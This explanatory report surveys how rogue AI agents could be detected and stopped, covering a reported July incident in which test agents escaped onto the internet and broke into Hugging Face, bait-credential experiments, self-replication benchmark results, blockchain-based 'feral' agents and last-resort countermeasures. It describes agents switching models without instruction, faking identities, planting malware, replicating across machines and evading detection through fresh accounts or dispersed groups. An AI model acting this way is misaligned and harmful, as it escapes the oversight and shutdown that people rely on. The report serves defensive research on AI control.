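The provider can see much more than is visible on the network, including the account and usually the text of each call. But some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. An agent can also change providers. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that agents at Irregular, a testing lab, changed their underlying model without being told to. If the new model belongs to another company, the first provider sees an account stop making calls and the second sees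 a new customer. The two would have to compare records to follow the agent.

### What the July break-in adds

Bollinger and colleagues say they had not validated their framework against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". About two weeks after they published it, OpenAI's agents were on the open internet. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes other cases that soon followed, which OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on a single day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

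The July incident was a first test of the framework, with mixed results. Watching traffic to model providers would not have helped outsiders, because the agents' model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

The agents used great skill to break into Hugging Face for a trivial goal, which was to learn how a test is scored. Hugging Face could see the skill, but the goal became clear only from OpenAI's transcripts. The account and hostname that connected the two companies' cases were ordinary clues, and agents that used a fresh account for each job would have been harder to trace.

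### Who could see and stop an agent

| Where the agent runs | Who could see it | Who could stop it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own servers | The lab, through model calls, machines and logs | The lab | Nobody is watching that run |
| Any computer, using a commercial model interface | The model provider and the computer's owner | The provider, by closing the account; the owner, by ending the program | It resembles an ordinary customer |
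| Rented machines, using open weights | The cloud company, through payments, chip use and traffic | The cloud company | It resembles ordinary AI work, perhaps under a false name |
| Privately owned hardware, using open weights | The owner; the internet provider sees only its traffic | The owner, or police who find the machine; the internet provider can cut it off | The owner is unaware of it or is running it on purpose |

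If an agent runs on open weights, which anyone can download, searchers have no model provider to ask about it. A cloud company can switch off a rented machine within seconds once it knows which one the agent is using, but the agent may have rented others elsewhere.

Agents running on privately owned hardware are the hardest to find. They leave almost no traces visible from outside, according to Bollinger and colleagues, and a complaint from someone an agent has contacted may be the only sign that it exists. AI incident databases accept such complaints, but nobody has to investigate them. If an agent's copies all contact one fixed address, defenders could take over that address, as they do with botnets. Licences built into chips could also reach these agents, but such licences are still only a proposal.

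A searcher also cannot count on the model to refuse harmful work. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 repositories of open models modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals, and users had downloaded them 43.1 million times.

### Bait credentials

Defenders can also detect an agent by planting bait credentials, which are false keys or passwords that no legitimate program has a reason to use. Anyone who tries one sets off an alarm, and the service can block them immediately. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but it works only if the agent finds the bait and uses it.

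In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested bait on agents in an isolated lab. In the first test, the system had leaked a real key. The agent ignored the decoys placed beside it, used the real key, and reached the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then removed the leak, put bait in its place, and ran 60 sessions with a second model.

| Set-up | Agent obtained the records | Service blocked the agent |
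|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed and bait in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the key did all the prevention. The bait added an alarm and showed which client had set it off.

In November 2026, Ghifiardi set groups of agents against the same defences. In one run, three agents used the bait 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and the service immediately revoked each one's access. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

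In a separate run with a different model, a legitimate agent that already had a valid key used the bait instead and lost its access. Bait therefore causes false alarms with AI agents that would be rare with ordinary programs, which use only the keys they are given. A short block, such as Ghifiardi's 15-minute one, is a sensible response.

Both models were small, and a leading model might recognise bait more easily. But bait suits agents that collect credentials in bulk, as the July agents did. Suppose a company hides ten bait credentials among 956 real ones, the number of secrets that agents read from OpenAI's systems on 19 July. If an agent tries 100 of the 966 at random, the chance that it uses at least one piece of bait is

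$$1 - \frac{\binom{956}{100}}{\binom{966}{100}} \approx 0.67$$

or about two in three. An agent that tried only the three or four credentials it needed would probably escape notice.

### How well models can replicate

Finding one agent is not enough if it can make copies. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed replication among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

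Meanwhile, models were getting better at the skills involved. AISI's RepliBench tests these skills separately, with tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at getting money and computing power and worse at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

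Scoring each step separately makes the whole process look easier than it is. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a server set up for the experiment, copy a model and a loop program onto it, and get the copy running. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

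| Model | Released | Success rate without refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | – | 19% | 9 of 124 |
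| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | – | 33% | 16 of 59 |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's, and their scores measure how well they could spread another model. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

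Later copies in a chain succeeded less often at copying themselves. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the second round of copying worked 9% of the time and the third 6%. Copies could still multiply at a 6% success rate if they had enough time. Air and colleagues give ten days as the median time a company takes to detect an intrusion, and a copy that made one attempt an hour for that long would produce about 14 more.

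This calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable targets, which the internet may not have. The experiment provided the targets and named each one in the instructions. Each had a suitable GPU, one simple flaw and no extra defences. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. The targets' weak defences may matter less, because the July agents broke into a real company's systems.

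Copying a model is also conspicuous. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and a server that suddenly receives such a file and starts running its GPU at full power should attract attention, though it may not in a data centre where customers do this every day. An agent could instead copy only its loop program and notes, which are tiny, and keep calling a commercial model, but the model's provider could then cut off its access.

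Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, which weakens the case for relying on model providers to spot rogue agents. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought that models on consumer hardware reasoned too poorly to be much of a threat. But Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate in the replication test, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to fit on consumer GPUs.

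Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review appeared in October but covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it misses the sharp rise in the Palisade results. They also argue that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, since nobody should release a replicating agent onto the internet to see how far it gets. That problem applies to newer models too.

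Models that can replicate do not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. By late October 2026, Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, but in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

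### Agents built so that nobody can stop them

Some people deliberately build agents that they cannot switch off. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes two technologies that make this possible. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain, and a program stored on one keeps running even if its author wants to withdraw it. Sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, lets an agent create and keep its own keys, so even the person who started the agent cannot read its memory or sign on its behalf.

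Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, combines the two. Its agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. They issue digital tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. An agent that runs out of money freezes, but anyone can revive it, even decades later, by topping up its wallet.

The owner of such an agent may die, lose the keys or lose interest. Nothing on the blockchain records this, so the agent continues to trade. Nobody checks its work any more, and its behaviour may drift as it rewrites itself or changes models. Hu and Fangting call these agents "feral", like domestic animals that have returned to the wild. Anyone the agent harmed would have no operator to complain to or sue.

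One thought experiment tested a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Someone could fake an owner's death to steal the agent, or an agent could hire people to pose as its owner and in effect inherit itself. Each defence against these attacks required more identity checks, which also made a false identity more valuable.

These agents are somewhat easier to stop than the word "unstoppable" suggests. Sealed hardware protects an agent's secrets, but the machine's owner can still cut the power. The agent would then survive only if it had a copy elsewhere with access to its keys. Hu and Fangting also point out that companies at the edges of a blockchain can refuse to deal with an agent, such as when the issuer of a digital currency freezes the agent's funds.

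An owner who wants to avoid leaving a feral agent behind could set up a dead-man switch. The program that pays for the agent's computing could require the owner's signature once a year and stop paying without it. This works only if the agent cannot move the money into its own wallet.

### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines three measures against a dangerous AI that has already spread around the world. A country could in principle take these measures quickly and alone. None is a reliable solution, according to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

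The most violent option is to explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics over a wide area. The pulse would also damage power grids and the equipment that hospitals depend on, and another nuclear power might retaliate. AI systems outside the affected area would keep running.

The second measure is to shut down the internet worldwide. Deep News reports that the internet's distributed design makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic harm. A shutdown would also work best on agents that need a model provider or a lease, which operators can usually stop anyway. An agent running a downloaded model on its own machine could wait for the connection to return, while the people looking for it would lose their own means of communication.

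The third is to send specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. This would do less damage at first, but people would have to keep control of the hunters too. The Welchia worm was apparently meant to help, but it caused harm of its own.

Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it.

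### Whether rogue agents could afford to keep running

Some researchers doubt that a rogue population could get enough computing power to make such measures necessary. The GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Payments on that scale attract attention, and cloud companies can close the accounts. If the agents steal computing power instead, the owners of the machines may notice that their GPUs are busy. Running more copies lets the agents do more work but also makes them easier to detect.

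Others reply that renting GPUs often requires little proof of identity, and that agents could pay people to act as intermediaries. Agents could also work in small, separate groups, so that finding one group would not expose the rest. Criminal networks and insurgencies have survived for years this way.

Both sides may be right about populations of different sizes. A few dozen copies of a small model would cost no more than a few thousand dollars a day and could probably last a long time. Competing with large companies for GPUs would be much harder. But a group does not have to be huge to be dangerous, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the same rental price, 700 copies would cost roughly $17,000 to $34,000 a day, although agents that capable would probably need more expensive machines.
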